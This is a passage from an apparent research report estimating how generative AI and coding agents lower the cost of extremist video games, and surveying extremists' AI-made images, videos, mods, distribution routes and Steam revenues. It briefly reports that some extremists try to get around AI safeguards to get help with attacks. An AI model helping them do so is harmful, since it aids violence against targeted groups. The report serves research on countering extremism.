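The cost of the first working copy falls by 72 percent. The cost of code falls most, since agents now deliver nearly everything that is clearly described to them. I assumed a smaller saving for art because it scored lowest in the June test, and because Bai and colleagues found that only one of their four AI models ever got AI-generated 3D models working in a finished game. For sound, writing and translation, I assumed that the tools produce a usable draft and a person only has to check it.

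Design and testing take up a fifth of the hours without AI and just over half with it, so further progress in writing code would save little more. Even if code, art, sound, writing and translation took no time, the group would still pay about $2,050. If the savings on code and art were half as large as assumed, the game would cost $7,300, a fall of 44 percent.

A maker who doesn't care much about quality can save more. Someone who spends a 16-hour weekend on a game and pays for one AI build spends about $550, counting the time at the same wage of $25 an hour. Without AI, a skilled hobbyist might have needed 100 hours to make something equally crude, and that time would be worth $2,500. People who can't program gain the most, because they previously had to learn how or hire someone.

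Cheaper production should add more crude extremist games than good ones. The producer imagined earlier valued a game's audience and income at $2,000 and faced $1,000 in distribution costs, which leaves at most $1,000 for production. The careful game still costs too much at $3,675, but the weekend game doesn't. The weekend game would presumably attract fewer players, so it would also be worth less to the producer, and many such games would still not be worth releasing.

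Crudeness is less of a drawback for propaganda than for commercial games. A provocateur may need only a shocking trailer, and committed sympathisers may put up with dull levels. But a game meant to hold outsiders' attention needs sensible difficulty, variety and reliable controls. A game whose rules express an ideology, as those of *KZ Manager* do, also needs someone to work out what the rules should imply. Agents can implement such rules from a description, but the benchmarks don't test whether agents can invent them.

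### Mods and standalone games

Generative AI probably saves more on standalone games than on mods. Suppose a simple mod that changes the enemies' appearance and adds some text takes 40 hours without AI, or $1,000. If AI cuts that to 15 hours and $25 in fees, the mod costs $400. The maker saves $600, or 60 percent, compared with $9,325, or 72 percent, for the small shooter. The mod costs little even without AI because the original game's developers have already done most of the work.

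Generative tools help with some kinds of mod more than others. Replacing a game's voices once meant finding and recording actors, so voice tools remove most of the cost. Rebuilding parts of a game is harder to automate. Zhou and colleagues found that agents passed 81 percent of the checks on easy tasks and only 35 percent on hard ones, averaged over 21 models. They did best on visual effects and shaders, at 71 percent, and worst on arranging the objects in a scene, at 44 percent. They often created the right objects but put them in the wrong place or made them the wrong size. The tools therefore help more with changing a game's pictures than with adding a new level.

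No test has compared mods and standalone games directly. The Unity tasks came with complete projects, which ordinary modders rarely have, and each agent had only an hour. Modders working on a game without a modding kit must first understand code that its developers never published. Decompilation used to take volunteers months or years of tedious work, and the autumn ports suggest that agents can now do much of it quickly. The saving for those games could be very large, though publishers have already sent takedown notices.

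Robinson and Whittaker think sympathisers turned to mods partly because they lacked skill and resources. If so, cheaper production should lead more of them back to standalone games, especially simple browser games. Mods would still offer professional artwork and a game that people already like. A future edition of the ETGD could test this prediction, since the database already records each title's format.

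### Whether subsidised prices exaggerate the saving

Luke Dicken, who led AI at the games publisher Take-Two until April 2026, told Parker that the leading AI companies sell their services below cost. He called the wave of ports "an artificially enlarged problem right now" and expects it to shrink, but not disappear, if the AI boom collapses. By the same argument, any game made with these tools is currently cheaper to make than it would be if AI companies charged the full cost of their services.

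Outsiders can't check how far AI prices fall short of costs, but they can calculate the effect of higher fees. If AI fees rose fivefold, the fees for the small shooter would go from $300 to $1,500 and the first working copy would cost $4,875, still 62 percent less than without AI. Fees would have to rise about 32-fold to eliminate the saving, because most of the remaining cost is people's time.

Higher fees would affect the weekend game more. Its fees would rise from about $150 to $750 and its total cost from $550 to $1,150, which is more than the imagined producer could afford. Many hobbyists don't count their own time as a cost, so for them the fees are nearly the whole cost. Dicken's objection is therefore strongest for the crude games that cheap tools seem most likely to add.

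But makers could switch to a cheaper model. Zhou and colleagues used list prices per token to calculate costs, which ranged from $0.81 to about $50 per task. Higher-priced models often scored only a little better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 66.4 at $1.94 a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.5 at $24.88. In the August test, the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 62.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7, which had led the June test.

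DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so other companies can run them for a fee. Those companies have no model of their own to promote, so they have less reason to sell at a loss for long. Nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. An end to subsidies would probably make the most ambitious games more expensive to build for a while, but their makers still would not have to pay a programmer.

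## What extremists have made with generative tools so far

Extremists began using generative tools almost as soon as the public could get them, and have used them mostly for pictures, sound and short videos. There are few signs of their use in games. Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers who watch extremist accounts and channels, so it covers public posts much better than private work. Millar (2026), in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI*, writes that understanding how extremists exploit AI still needs significant work.

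### Images, voices and songs

In December 2023 a spokesman for Hamas's military wing claimed that Israeli soldiers wear nappies. According to *AI Jihad* (Siegel, 2024), AI-made pictures of soldiers in nappies then appeared on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, along with faked recordings in which Israeli commanders seemed to admit it. People shared the pictures as jokes, so nobody needed to believe they were real. Siegel attributes the campaign to Hamas, but the examples are ordinary social media posts, which sympathisers could have made without being asked.

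Other images are meant to deceive. Klepper (2025) reports in *Making nightmares into reality* that fake pictures of bloodied babies in bombed buildings circulated during the same war, and that violent groups in the Middle East and antisemitic groups in the United States used them to recruit. Hames (2025) examined a photograph of White Vanguard, a tiny British neo-Nazi group, in *The Far Right Likes to Hallucinate Threats. So Does AI*. It showed twelve people in black behind a banner, but one man seemed to have a single leg, and another's hip merged into his neighbour's. These flaws suggest the picture was AI-made, and the group may have used it to look bigger than it is.

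Cloned voices spread from about 2023. Siegel found TikTok videos in which cartoon characters and famous YouTubers appear to sing nasheeds, unaccompanied Islamic songs that al-Qaeda and Islamic State use to rally supporters. Some of the videos had hundreds of thousands of views. Klepper, citing SITE Intelligence Group, a firm that tracks extremists, reports that Islamic State has made fake recordings of its own leaders reciting scripture.

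### Video

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism, published *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), an analysis of about 500 accounts, channels and websites that support Islamic State. It covers a month across December 2025 and January 2026. AI is a small part of the study, but Ayad notes that supporters have experimented with using it to turn written material into audio, create newscasts and make new videos of dead ideologues. In 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), Ayad describes one such video, which places the group's late leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in a meadow full of flowers.

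Much of the popular material in that study was old footage. One Bengali-language Facebook account drew 359,000 views in a month with eight snippets of official Islamic State videos, and a TikTok account that posted clips from the group's early years drew 283,000. Islamic State supporters can find an audience without AI, at least while platforms leave such clips up.

The other study, ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), covers only AI-made material. Over six months, ISD's researchers found 150 videos on 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. The makers mostly took formats that were already popular and replaced the people in them. During the football World Cup, for example, TikTok users were using a template to put themselves in the stands, and some makers used it to put jihadist attackers there instead. Others made attackers dance or turned official propaganda into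 anime.

That averages 36,000 views per video, which is probably higher than the average for the genre. The researchers found the videos through keyword searches and TikTok's recommendations, which would have been less likely to turn up videos that hardly anyone watched. View counts can also overstate how many people watched, since one fan can watch a clip ten times and someone scrolling past may count as a viewer.

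ISD sorts the videos' makers into committed supporters of Islamic State or al-Qaeda, fans of attackers who killed Christians, and trolls who want attention. It thinks most people involved with this material share a taste for violence more than an ideology. The word "propaganda" therefore fits the videos awkwardly, but many are still targeted hate because they celebrate the murder of people for their religion.

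*An 'Ode to Violence'* (Lucini, 2026) describes AI-generated videos that show killers dancing at the places they attacked, often with the number of victims on screen. People in the extreme right, the True Crime Community and jihadist support scenes all made them with Viggle AI, a free app that animates a still picture. In the comments, some viewers asked for a particular murderer next, and others wanted to know more about an attack. Lucini's team did not count the videos, so the study shows that the practice exists in each scene but little about how common it is.

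The evidence is thinner for a wave of violent AI cartoons about fruit and vegetables. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) links them to free and low-cost video apps. STV News' *AI clips of violent fruits and vegetables on TikTok ‘could radicalise children’* mentions a "Carrot Khalifah" whose speech echoes an Islamic State slogan, and an account that also refers to the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division. But someone may parody a slogan because they find it ridiculous. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* rightly objects that the headlines presented the harm to children as settled when the research was much more tentative.

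### Translation and advice

Translation may be the most useful thing AI does for these groups, and it is the hardest to observe. SITE told Klepper that Islamic State uses AI to translate messages quickly into several languages. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) also lists translation among extremists' main uses, along with propaganda and, more recently, attack planning. But subtitles don't show whether a person or software wrote them. Ayad found a Telegram channel with 389 old Islamic State videos subtitled in Bengali, and the description doesn't establish whether volunteers or software did the work.

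In June 2025, according to Neves, Islamic State's Afghan branch also presented AI as a morally neutral tool and suggested which products to use. Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026) reports that the branch's English-language magazine recommended chatbots for research and propaganda but warned supporters not to type in anything that could expose them. Klepper writes that members of the US House of Representatives were told that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had held training workshops. In ISD's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda* (2026), Ayad says uses range from memes to a smaller group's attempts to get around AI safeguards and get help with attacks.

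Guides and workshops show interest in AI tools, but not how many people followed the advice, and ISD found that the young makers of the TikTok videos ignored it. Neves, who tracks extremists for Moonshot, judges that they remain well behind cybercriminals in the scale and sophistication of their AI use. A few have started to build their own chatbots, such as the early-stage neo-Nazi model described in Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026).

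### Games

The documented cases in games are mods with AI-made voices or dialogue, including some for *Baldur's Gate 3*, a 2023 fantasy game. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund, who found these mods, don't say how many there were, and they left the wider use of AI in extremist games for later editions of the database.

No one appears to have publicly identified an extremist game from 2025 or 2026 as built with generative tools, though a case that surfaced only on a Telegram channel, or in a language few researchers read, would be easy to miss. The closest case is *Tenderloin Night Shift*, the shooter about homeless people in San Francisco, which was made with generative tools but promoted no extremist cause. The public knows how it was made because its maker boasted about it.

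Ayad found Islamic State supporters remaking the group's films with Roblox characters, but does not describe the videos as AI-made. The remakes include the group's best-known English-language film, with a narrator who imitates the original one. One video, whose voiceover tells Muslim players to "eliminate" disbelievers, had 26,700 views. Users have posted such videos for about five years, and the makers tend to say it is all role-play.

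Extremists very likely used AI in at least some of the games and mods they made in 2025 and 2026. If they kept making about 20 a year, the ETGD's figure for 2024, they made about 40 in those two years. Even if only one maker in ten had used AI for any of the code or art, the chance that none of the 40 titles contained any would be about 1.5 percent. The real share is probably higher, given how common these tools have become among hobbyists. This estimate doesn't show whether anyone has had an agent build most of an extremist game.

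Such a game could exist without anyone having reported it. The ETGD's search ended in August 2024. Finished code rarely shows whether a person or a model wrote it, and a maker who wants credit for hard work has a reason not to mention using a model. AI companies can see what users ask their hosted models to do, but Neves notes that their published reports on misuse deal mostly with cybercriminals.

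### What forecasters expected

The early warnings were about text. In 2019 researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writings, and showed that it could produce new text in each style. In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the same institute reported that its successor, GPT-3, could do this from a few examples, without retraining, and warned that it could be used to radicalise people on a large scale.

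They were right about what the models could do. It is much harder to establish whether extremists then published machine-written text in bulk, for the same reason that it is hard with translation. None of the studies described here tried to measure this.

The main early warning about games came in February 2023 from *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Siegel 2023), which reports the researchers' own tests of the tools then available. ChatGPT wrote game storylines built on Islamic State and far-right themes, along with simple code to change a game's graphics. Image tools produced 3D objects and promotional art for an imaginary game about the attack on the US Capitol. The researchers predicted that extremists would soon produce games, songs and short videos quickly, in greater numbers and at much higher quality.

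Songs and videos appeared as forecast, but they were not as good. ISD calls the TikTok material "slop" because it is crude, and its makers seem to care more about whether a clip spreads than whether it looks professional. The forecast was also about organisations, whereas most of the makers ISD found were fans and trolls whom no group controls.

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent expectations from five workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025. The 43 participants were specialists who deal with harmful content online, and one workshop was on violent extremism. Participants expected more propaganda, in more languages, from people with less skill, and much of it designed to entertain. They also worried about chatbots that recruit. Several of these expectations were based partly on what participants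 had already observed. One specialist had seen accounts that used AI-made anime to promote a standard propaganda line and got more likes than any of their affiliates' earlier posts.

The workshops took place at Google's offices, and most of the researchers worked for the company, which sells such tools. That might have softened what people said, though the published comments are fairly critical. A more serious limit is that each topic had only eight to ten participants, chosen for their expertise in fighting the problem. Such experts see successful AI propaganda more often than the videos nobody watched.

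Other experts expect AI to have less effect. ISD reports that Ayad told *The Guardian* that much of what AI does for jihadists is "enabling what's already there". Broekaret and Clarke criticise assuming that any tactic a new technology makes possible will transform terrorism or radicalise people en masse. The evidence so far supports their view, since AI has mainly given existing supporters a faster way to make the kinds of thing they already shared. But all of these studies describe the supply of propaganda, so they can't show whether it changed viewers' minds.

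### Why video has come before games

A short video takes almost no effort to make because a template supplies the movement, the joke and often the music, and the user adds a face. Even the weekend game imagined earlier would take 16 hours, and someone would have to decide what the player does.

Videos are also easier to spread than games. A video plays as soon as it appears in someone's feed, and the platform recommends it to other users. After ISD's research accounts had viewed five of the jihadist videos, TikTok began recommending more. Players have to hear about a game, find it and usually download a file from strangers, which feels risky when the strangers are neo-Nazis.

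One account that ISD reviewed posted 25 anime versions of official Islamic State propaganda between June and August 2026, which drew about 137,000 views. Suppose each took ten minutes to make and the average view lasted ten seconds. About four hours' work would then have produced roughly 380 hours of viewing. To match that rate, a game that took 16 hours to make would need about 2,900 people to play it for half an hour each. *Heimat Defender* had more than 8,000 downloads in a day, but an organisation funded and publicised it, and most amateurs could not count on similar support.

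Half an hour in a game may influence a person quite differently from 180 ten-second clips, though nobody has compared them. But someone who mainly wants attention, as many of these makers do, has little reason to make a game.

Propagandists can also get the look of a game without making one. GNET describes a 33-second clip on a neo-Nazi Telegram channel that added slogans about exterminating "invaders" to edited Minecraft footage. The Roblox remakes of Islamic State films also borrow the look of an existing game.

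The opposing case is that games are just arriving later than video and audio. Video and voice tools were good enough by 2023 or 2024, but coding agents could not build complete games with any reliability until 2026, and the flood of AI-made ports began that September. Research also takes time. Viggle AI launched in March 2024, and Lucini's study of its extremist users appeared nearly two years later. On the same timetable, studies of the extremist games of autumn 2026 would not appear until well into 2028.

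This is a good reason not to treat the present record as a forecast, but it applies less to crude games, which are most of what extremists have made. PC Gamer reports on *Codex Mortis*, an ordinary shooter whose maker billed it as the first fully playable game created entirely with AI, and mentions a browser game that a hobby programmer had generated with ChatGPT. According to 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever*, a cheap copy of a simple game takes a few hours to make. Gerhard Lauck's *SA Mann*, a reskinned *Pac-Man*, was that kind of copy, and the tools to generate one like it were probably ready before 2026.

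Repeating the ETGD search would help decide between the two explanations. If production cost was the obstacle, the number of standalone and browser games should rise steeply from late 2026. If that number barely changes through 2027 while the AI videos multiply, the makers could have produced games cheaply but mostly didn't want to. The researchers would have to search about as hard as they did in 2023 and 2024, or a change in the count could reflect only a change in effort.

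## How extremist games find players and earn money

Extremist games reach players through groups' own shops and websites, mainstream stores, mod sites, file archives, messaging channels and player-built worlds. The routes with the most potential players tend to be those where a company can remove the game. Generative tools make games cheaper to produce, but they don't give people more time to play, so more games could divide the same audience.

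### Routes to players

The National Alliance sold *Ethnic Cleansing* and *White Law* on disc by mail order for $14.88 each. Selling directly meant that it paid no commission and no store could refuse the games, but few people outside the movement would have seen its catalogue. Websites later removed the need for discs and postage, but they did not make such games much easier for outsiders to find. Abrams and Stern note that the two *Angry Goy* games are available almost only on extremist sites, which limits their reach. *Heimat Defender* did far better, but Ein Prozent promoted it to an existing following.

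A mainstream store shows a game to people who have never heard of its makers. In 2024 Thompson and Lamphere-Englund found 16 of the ETGD's 155 titles on Steam, which then offered more than 73,000 games and had over 33 million players online at once. Steam collects the payments and gives an extremist title the same kind of page as any other game. It reportedly keeps 30 percent of the revenue. Because Steam can restrict or remove titles, some makers tone theirs down.

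A mod's potential audience is everyone who owns the original game, but they have to look for it. On a general mod site, a strategy fan searching for new maps might come across Nazi uniforms, unless the staff have deleted them. The site popular with the far right accepts anonymous uploads, including mods that other sites have removed. Its decentralised hosting protects it from the companies that would normally take such material offline. But most of its visitors are presumably already looking for this material, and the mods earn their makers little or nothing.

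Archives keep old games in circulation. Of the 94 titles that Thompson and Lamphere-Englund could still obtain, more than 50 were free to download from one large non-profit digital archive. The archive also suggests similar items based on labels that users attach, so someone who downloads one extremist game may see several more. The makers earn nothing from this and often have no control over it. Some of the groups that published these games have since declined, but their games remain available.

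Messaging channels suit makers with a small, loyal audience. KVLT Games could announce each new release to more than 2,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram, where it had chats in English and German. Another Telegram channel offers white supremacist arcade games to download or play in a browser. Outsiders are unlikely to find a channel unless someone sends them a link, and Telegram has closed some extremist channels after pressure from Europol, the EU's police agency.

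Player-built worlds are open to more strangers, and younger ones, than other kinds of extremist games. Anyone on Roblox can enter a world without paying or downloading another program. But a large platform doesn't guarantee a large audience, and the developers of the Uvalde map had only a small following on Roblox. Roblox can also delete a world at any time, although the teenage neo-Nazis returned under a new name, which suggests that deletion doesn't stop determined makers.

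### What the titles on Steam earned

Steam doesn't publish sales figures for individual games, so Thompson and Lamphere-Englund used estimates for 11 titles from Gamalytic, which calculates them from a game's reviews, playtime and rank. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz uses a simpler method, multiplying the number of reviews by 30, so a game with 200 reviews would have sold about 6,000 copies. That method is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and Gamalytic's ranges run from 50% to 150% of its central estimate. Estimates for notorious games may be too high, because people who buy one as a joke or to condemn it may be unusually likely to write a review.

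The central estimates for single titles range from 960 copies to 81,200. Grouping the titles by price gives this picture:

| Price | Titles | Estimated copies | Estimated gross revenue | After Steam's 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99–$3.16 | 6 | 191,000 | $214,500 | $150,200 |
| $4.99–$7.99 | 2 | 7,600 | $24,600 | $17,200 |
| $14.99–$19.99 | 3 | 32,200 | $480,500 | $336,400 |
| **All** | **11** | **231,000** | **$719,600** | **$503,700** |

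The total of about $720,000 is higher than the revenue of almost $600,000 given in the same study's summary. The summary's figure probably includes only the four titles with the highest revenue, which add up to $597,900. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, whose low ends add up to about $360,000 and high ends to about $1.08 million.

Most of the copies sold and most of the revenue came from different games. The six cheapest titles, which include crude misogynist and racist jokes selling for a dollar or two, account for 83 percent of the copies but only 30 percent of the revenue. Some people who buy a game for 99 cents never open it, so the sales figures probably overstate the number of players. The Alex Jones game alone brought in an estimated $318,100, or 44 percent of the total. It is also one of the most disputable entries in the database, and without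 it the total falls to about $401,500.

After Steam's cut, seven of the 11 titles earned more than the $13,000 that the small shooter in the earlier example would cost to make without AI. The other four earned between about $1,500 and $3,300. That is less than the $3,675 the shooter would cost with AI, but well above the $550 cost of a crude weekend game, so cheap tools could make even the worst sellers profitable.

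But a new extremist game probably won't sell as well as these. By fragwyz's estimate, the median Steam game with at least one review makes about $300, and 28 percent of games get no reviews. The median for the 11 extremist titles is $41,600. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because researchers are more likely to hear of an extremist game that sold 20,000 copies than of one that sold 12. Notoriety may also help hateful games sell better than ordinary ones.

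Thompson and Lamphere-Englund argue that even small sums help known extremists, because they often struggle to keep regular jobs. This is plausible for a solo developer but less convincing for an organisation that can ask supporters for donations, unless the game brings in money from people who would not donate.

### A farming game for a whites-only settlement

A recent case that may work in exactly that way is Return to the Land, a white separatist group with a whites-only settlement in the Ozark hills of Arkansas. Axios' *The rise of whites-only "heritage communities"* (2026) reports that the group plans a network of settlements across rural America, run essentially as private clubs to withstand legal challenges. An estate agent from St. Louis whose application the group rejected is contesting the plans (Froelich, *A federal lawsuit challenges the development of a whites-only community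 in Arkansas*, 2026).

GPAHE's *Whites-Only Return To The Land Settlement Raising Funds Through Video Games* (November 2026) revealed that Return To The Land was selling a farming game on Steam to fund its activities. GPAHE calls the game "seemingly innocent" and notes that Valve, which owns Steam, takes a cut of every sale.

The game doesn't clearly count as interactive propaganda. GPAHE describes a group that excludes people who aren't white and promotes the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. These positions are racist but are not in themselves support for violence, and a game about growing crops need not convey them. The game may well have no effect on players' beliefs.

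The game is more important as a source of income. Buyers can fund the settlement without sharing its views or knowing that it exists, and a moderator who looked only at the game's content would find nothing to remove. But because the group hides its politics, the game has to compete with every other farming game on Steam. Supporters could buy it as a donation, but sending the money directly would help more, since Steam keeps 30 percent.

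If the game cost $10, it would have to sell 5,000 copies to raise $35,000 after Steam's fee. That sum would be useful to a rural settlement, but most new games earn far less. Generative tools could improve the odds, because a group could release several harmless-looking games at little cost and would need only one to sell.

### People who watch instead of playing

Some extremist games probably have many more viewers than players. YouTube prohibits gaming content created or modified to glorify terrorist attacks, yet Abrams and Stern found many videos of *Fursan al-Aqsa* online, including on YouTube. Gamalytic estimates that the game has sold 7,000 copies. Ayad found Roblox remakes of Islamic State films, one of which had 26,700 views, nearly four times the estimated sales of *Fursan al-Aqsa*.

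Comparing views with sales overstates the video's influence, because a view can last a few seconds, whereas someone who paid $14.99 for a game probably played it for a while. Who made the video also matters, because a critic's playthrough shows viewers the propaganda along with a reason to reject it. A useful count would separate critics' videos from admirers' videos and record how long people watched.

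The makers of the BONELAB re-enactments that GPAHE reported on TikTok in October 2026 filmed them inside a commercial game, so they didn't need an extremist one. A database of extremist games would miss these videos, and so would download figures, unless the makers also released a mod with the weapons or locations. The videos are valuable to their makers because people watch them, and TikTok's recommendations distribute them.

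News coverage and social media posts can also bring a game an audience. The Express Tribune's *New Steam game, Plantation Simulator, goes viral over rascist content* (2026) describes a game released on 12 May 2026 in which the player whips Black workers to make a farm more productive. On 21 May an X account posted about the backlash and included 41 seconds of gameplay. Lead Stories' *Plantation Simulator Game With 'Whipping Black People' WAS Released On Steam* (2026) then confirmed that the game was real. Steam receives around 80 new games a day, and a post condemning this one showed its name and gameplay to people who would not otherwise have noticed it.

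Outrage gives a provocateur free advertising, but it may not bring many sales, because most people who share an outrageous clip don't want to buy the game. It also increases the risk of removal. Steam took down the seven "troll" games in 2020 after a widespread backlash, and the maker of *Tenderloin Night Shift* withdrew his game within days. Whether outrage helps probably depends on what the maker wants. A scandal brings attention even if the store removes the game, but a maker who wants steady income may lose all of it.

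Researchers could use the dates on Steam reviews to help measure whether outrage increases a game's sales. For example, a jump in reviews of *Plantation Simulator* after 21 May would suggest that the outrage sold copies. Nobody appears to have done this for an extremist game.

### The surge of AI-made games on Steam

Ordinary games offer the best evidence of what happens when production suddenly gets cheaper. Since January 2024 Valve has required developers to state on a game's store page whether they used generative AI. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, published in December 2026, gives counts from SteamDB, a site that tracks the store's catalogue:

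| Release year | Games with an AI disclosure | Games without one | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,215 | 16,194 | 12% |
| 2025 | 4,677 | 16,493 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 12,311 | 17,243 | 42% |

GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, an independent count, gives a share of 20.1 percent for 2025 and 41.0 percent for 2026 so far. The share has also risen quickly within the year. Fragwyz checked about 53,600 games and found that roughly one new game in three had a disclosure by the middle of 2026. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis that found disclosures on almost half of October's new releases.

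Games with an AI disclosure account for about 90 percent of the growth in releases since 2024. Some of their developers would have made a game anyway and just switched tools. But the number of games without a disclosure rose slightly over the same period, so most of the AI-assisted games probably would not have been made without the cheaper tools.

The disclosures are an imperfect measure of AI use. Developers fill them in themselves, and Plunkett (2026), in *Why Are Games Hiding Their Blatant AI Usage*, complains that some hide their AI use, so the true share is probably higher. But a disclosure may refer to a single AI-made picture. Fragwyz found that 72 percent of unsuccessful games with a disclosure mentioned images or textures, so the figures include many games that people programmed in the usual way.

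GamesRadar+ cites an analysis by the research company Alinea Analytics of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons that appeared on Steam in one month of autumn 2026. Only 17 percent ever had more than 10 people playing at the same time.

According to fragwyz, games with an AI disclosure are only about 55 percent as likely as others released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, a modest success of around 3,000 sales. That ratio hadn't improved in two years. But these games' share of all sales grew from 3–6 percent in 2024 to 10–27 percent in late 2025 and 2026, mainly because there were more of them and a few became hits.

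Players' dislike of AI may explain some of the shortfall. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, analysed 508,192 Steam reviews and compared games that disclose AI use with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels from rules. Players recommended the AI games less often, and many saw AI use as a sign that the developer put in little effort. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more AI-related criticism in negative reviews of games with an AI disclosure than in those of comparable games without one.

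Extremists' audiences may be more forgiving, since they have fewer games to choose from and care about the message. But to reach new people, an extremist game on Steam also needs ordinary customers, who will judge it like any other game.

### Whether more titles would mean more players

Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, conclude that the main obstacle for small developers was always getting players to find their games among thousands of others, not producing the games. Of about 20,000 games released on Steam in 2025, roughly half earned effectively nothing and only about 300 grossed more than $1 million. Both authors co-founded AI companies, one of which sells production tools to game developers, so their conclusion goes somewhat against their interest.

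They also suspected in July that releases might be levelling off as developers realised how crowded the market was, but with a month of 2026 left, Steam had already received 40 percent more games than in the whole of 2025. Developers evidently keep releasing games that hardly anyone plays, and extremists might do the same.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a similar argument about false news in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They expected generative AI to have a modest effect because demand, not supply, limits how far misinformation spreads. People who want it can already find more than they could read, so producing more adds little.

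This argument applies less well to extremist games. Somebody who wants racist memes can find more than they could ever look at, but the ETGD lists only 20 titles for 2024, many of them crude or hard to obtain. A sympathiser who would gladly play a good new one every month may not have had the chance. However, such a person could play an ordinary shooter or install a mod instead, and a new game would take time from their other activities. Limited attention therefore probably restricts extremist games too, but less than it restricts false news.

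Suppose there are 20 extremist games with 5,000 players each, or 100,000 players in all. Cheap tools then raise the number of games to 100, but the total audience grows by only 20 percent, to 120,000, so the average game has 1,200 players. A newspaper could truthfully report that the number of extremist games had increased fivefold, even though their total influence, assuming the same effect per player, had risen by only 20 percent.

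Even a fifth might be too high. One person who plays three of the games counts three times in the total, and the third game probably changes that person's mind less than the first did.

Smaller audiences per game would also discourage some makers. The producer imagined earlier valued a game's audience and income at $2,000. If that assumed 5,000 players, each one is worth 40 cents, and a game with 1,200 players is worth only $480. That is less than the $550 cost of making the weekend game, before the $1,000 cost of distributing it. Covering both costs takes about 3,900 players, so producers like this one would stop adding titles once the average fell below that. If the total audience grows steadily from 100,000 to 120,000 as the titles increase, the average reaches that point at around 26 titles.

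The example reaches 100 only if it includes makers who hardly care about audience size, such as hobbyists who enjoy making the games or want to impress a few friends. There may be many of them. Their games would increase a count like the ETGD's and give moderators more to remove, but they would add few players.

### Where new audiences might come from

The example assumes that new titles mostly compete for the existing audience, but they might also reach new people. If each of the 80 extra titles found 1,000 people whom no earlier title had reached, the total audience would rise from 100,000 to 180,000. Total influence would also rise by 80 percent, even though most of the new games would look like failures beside the old ones.

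The most obvious gap is in languages other than English, which most games in the ETGD use. Thompson and Lamphere-Englund archived nine games in Arabic, five in German, four in Farsi and no more than three in any other language. They searched mainly in English, so they certainly missed some, but an Indonesian or Polish extremist probably has few games to choose from in their own language. In the worked example of the small shooter, translation was one of the costs that AI cut most.

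Among ordinary games with disclosed AI use, fragwyz found that developers mentioned translation and adaptation for other countries for 18 percent of the successful games and 6 percent of the unsuccessful ones. This is weak evidence that translation brings success, since developers with a promising game and a larger budget are more likely to translate it. Translation alone wouldn't be enough for many extremist games. An American game about the Ku Klux Klan would make little sense to a militant in Indonesia, whose enemies are different. The makers would have to replace the characters and story too, which generative tools also make cheaper.

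Those tools could also serve groups too small to have had their own game. The ETGD has two titles tagged as identitarian and one as Christian theocrat. Someone could now make a game about a local dispute over a mosque or an asylum centre, with recognisable streets like the San Francisco ones in *Tenderloin Night Shift*. Such a game might have only a few hundred players, but they could live near its targets. Counting players would understate the harm, because the game would hurt the people it depicts even if it converted no one.

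Speed may matter most for reaching strangers. Interest in an attack or a protest peaks within days, and few makers could produce a game in that time. Nijm's *Fursan al-Aqsa* update about the attack of 7 October 2023 appeared 13 months later. A free Steam game about running over demonstrators did come out in 2020, the year of the protests over the murder of George Floyd, but it was crude, which probably made it quicker to produce. With a coding agent, someone could release a game while people were still searching for news of the event. But memes and edited videos will always be faster to make, and they need no installation.

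Steam reviews could help show whether generative AI tools bring new players to extremist games or divide the existing audience. Bazzaz and Cooper's data link each review to its writer's profile, including how many games the person owns and how long they have played. Researchers could use such data to check whether the accounts that reviewed a new extremist title had also reviewed older ones. If nearly all had, the new games would be dividing an existing audience. If most were new accounts, or came from countries with no earlier titles, the tools would have widened the games' reach. The method covers only Steam games and people who write reviews, so it would miss the smallest games, which cheap tools seem most likely to add.

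## Chatbots and game characters that argue for an ideology

Cheaper art and code lead to more extremist games but don't change the effect on each player. A game character that can argue with the player could increase that effect.

### What a conversation adds

A scripted character speaks lines written before the game's release. Players choose from replies the writer thought of, so a sceptical player soon has an objection the character can't answer. A character that runs on a language model composes its lines during the conversation. It can answer unexpected objections, draw on what the player said earlier and use arguments that suit that person. Human recruiters do this too, but each can talk to only a few people at a time.

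Such a character is also harder to check. A moderator can read every line of a scripted game, but when there is no fixed text, the moderator has to rely on test conversations and on the maker's instructions to the model, which may be hidden. The maker can't fully predict what the character will say either, and it may contradict the ideology.

The cost of conversation also grows with the audience. At the AI prices assumed earlier for the small shooter, seven replies of 300 words would cost about 10 cents, or about $500 for 5,000 players, which is nearly as much as the whole weekend game. A maker could avoid this cost by running a small open-weight model on the player's own computer.

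No one appears to have documented an extremist game with a character like this, so the evidence comes from chatbots and from experiments on persuasion.

### Extremist personas

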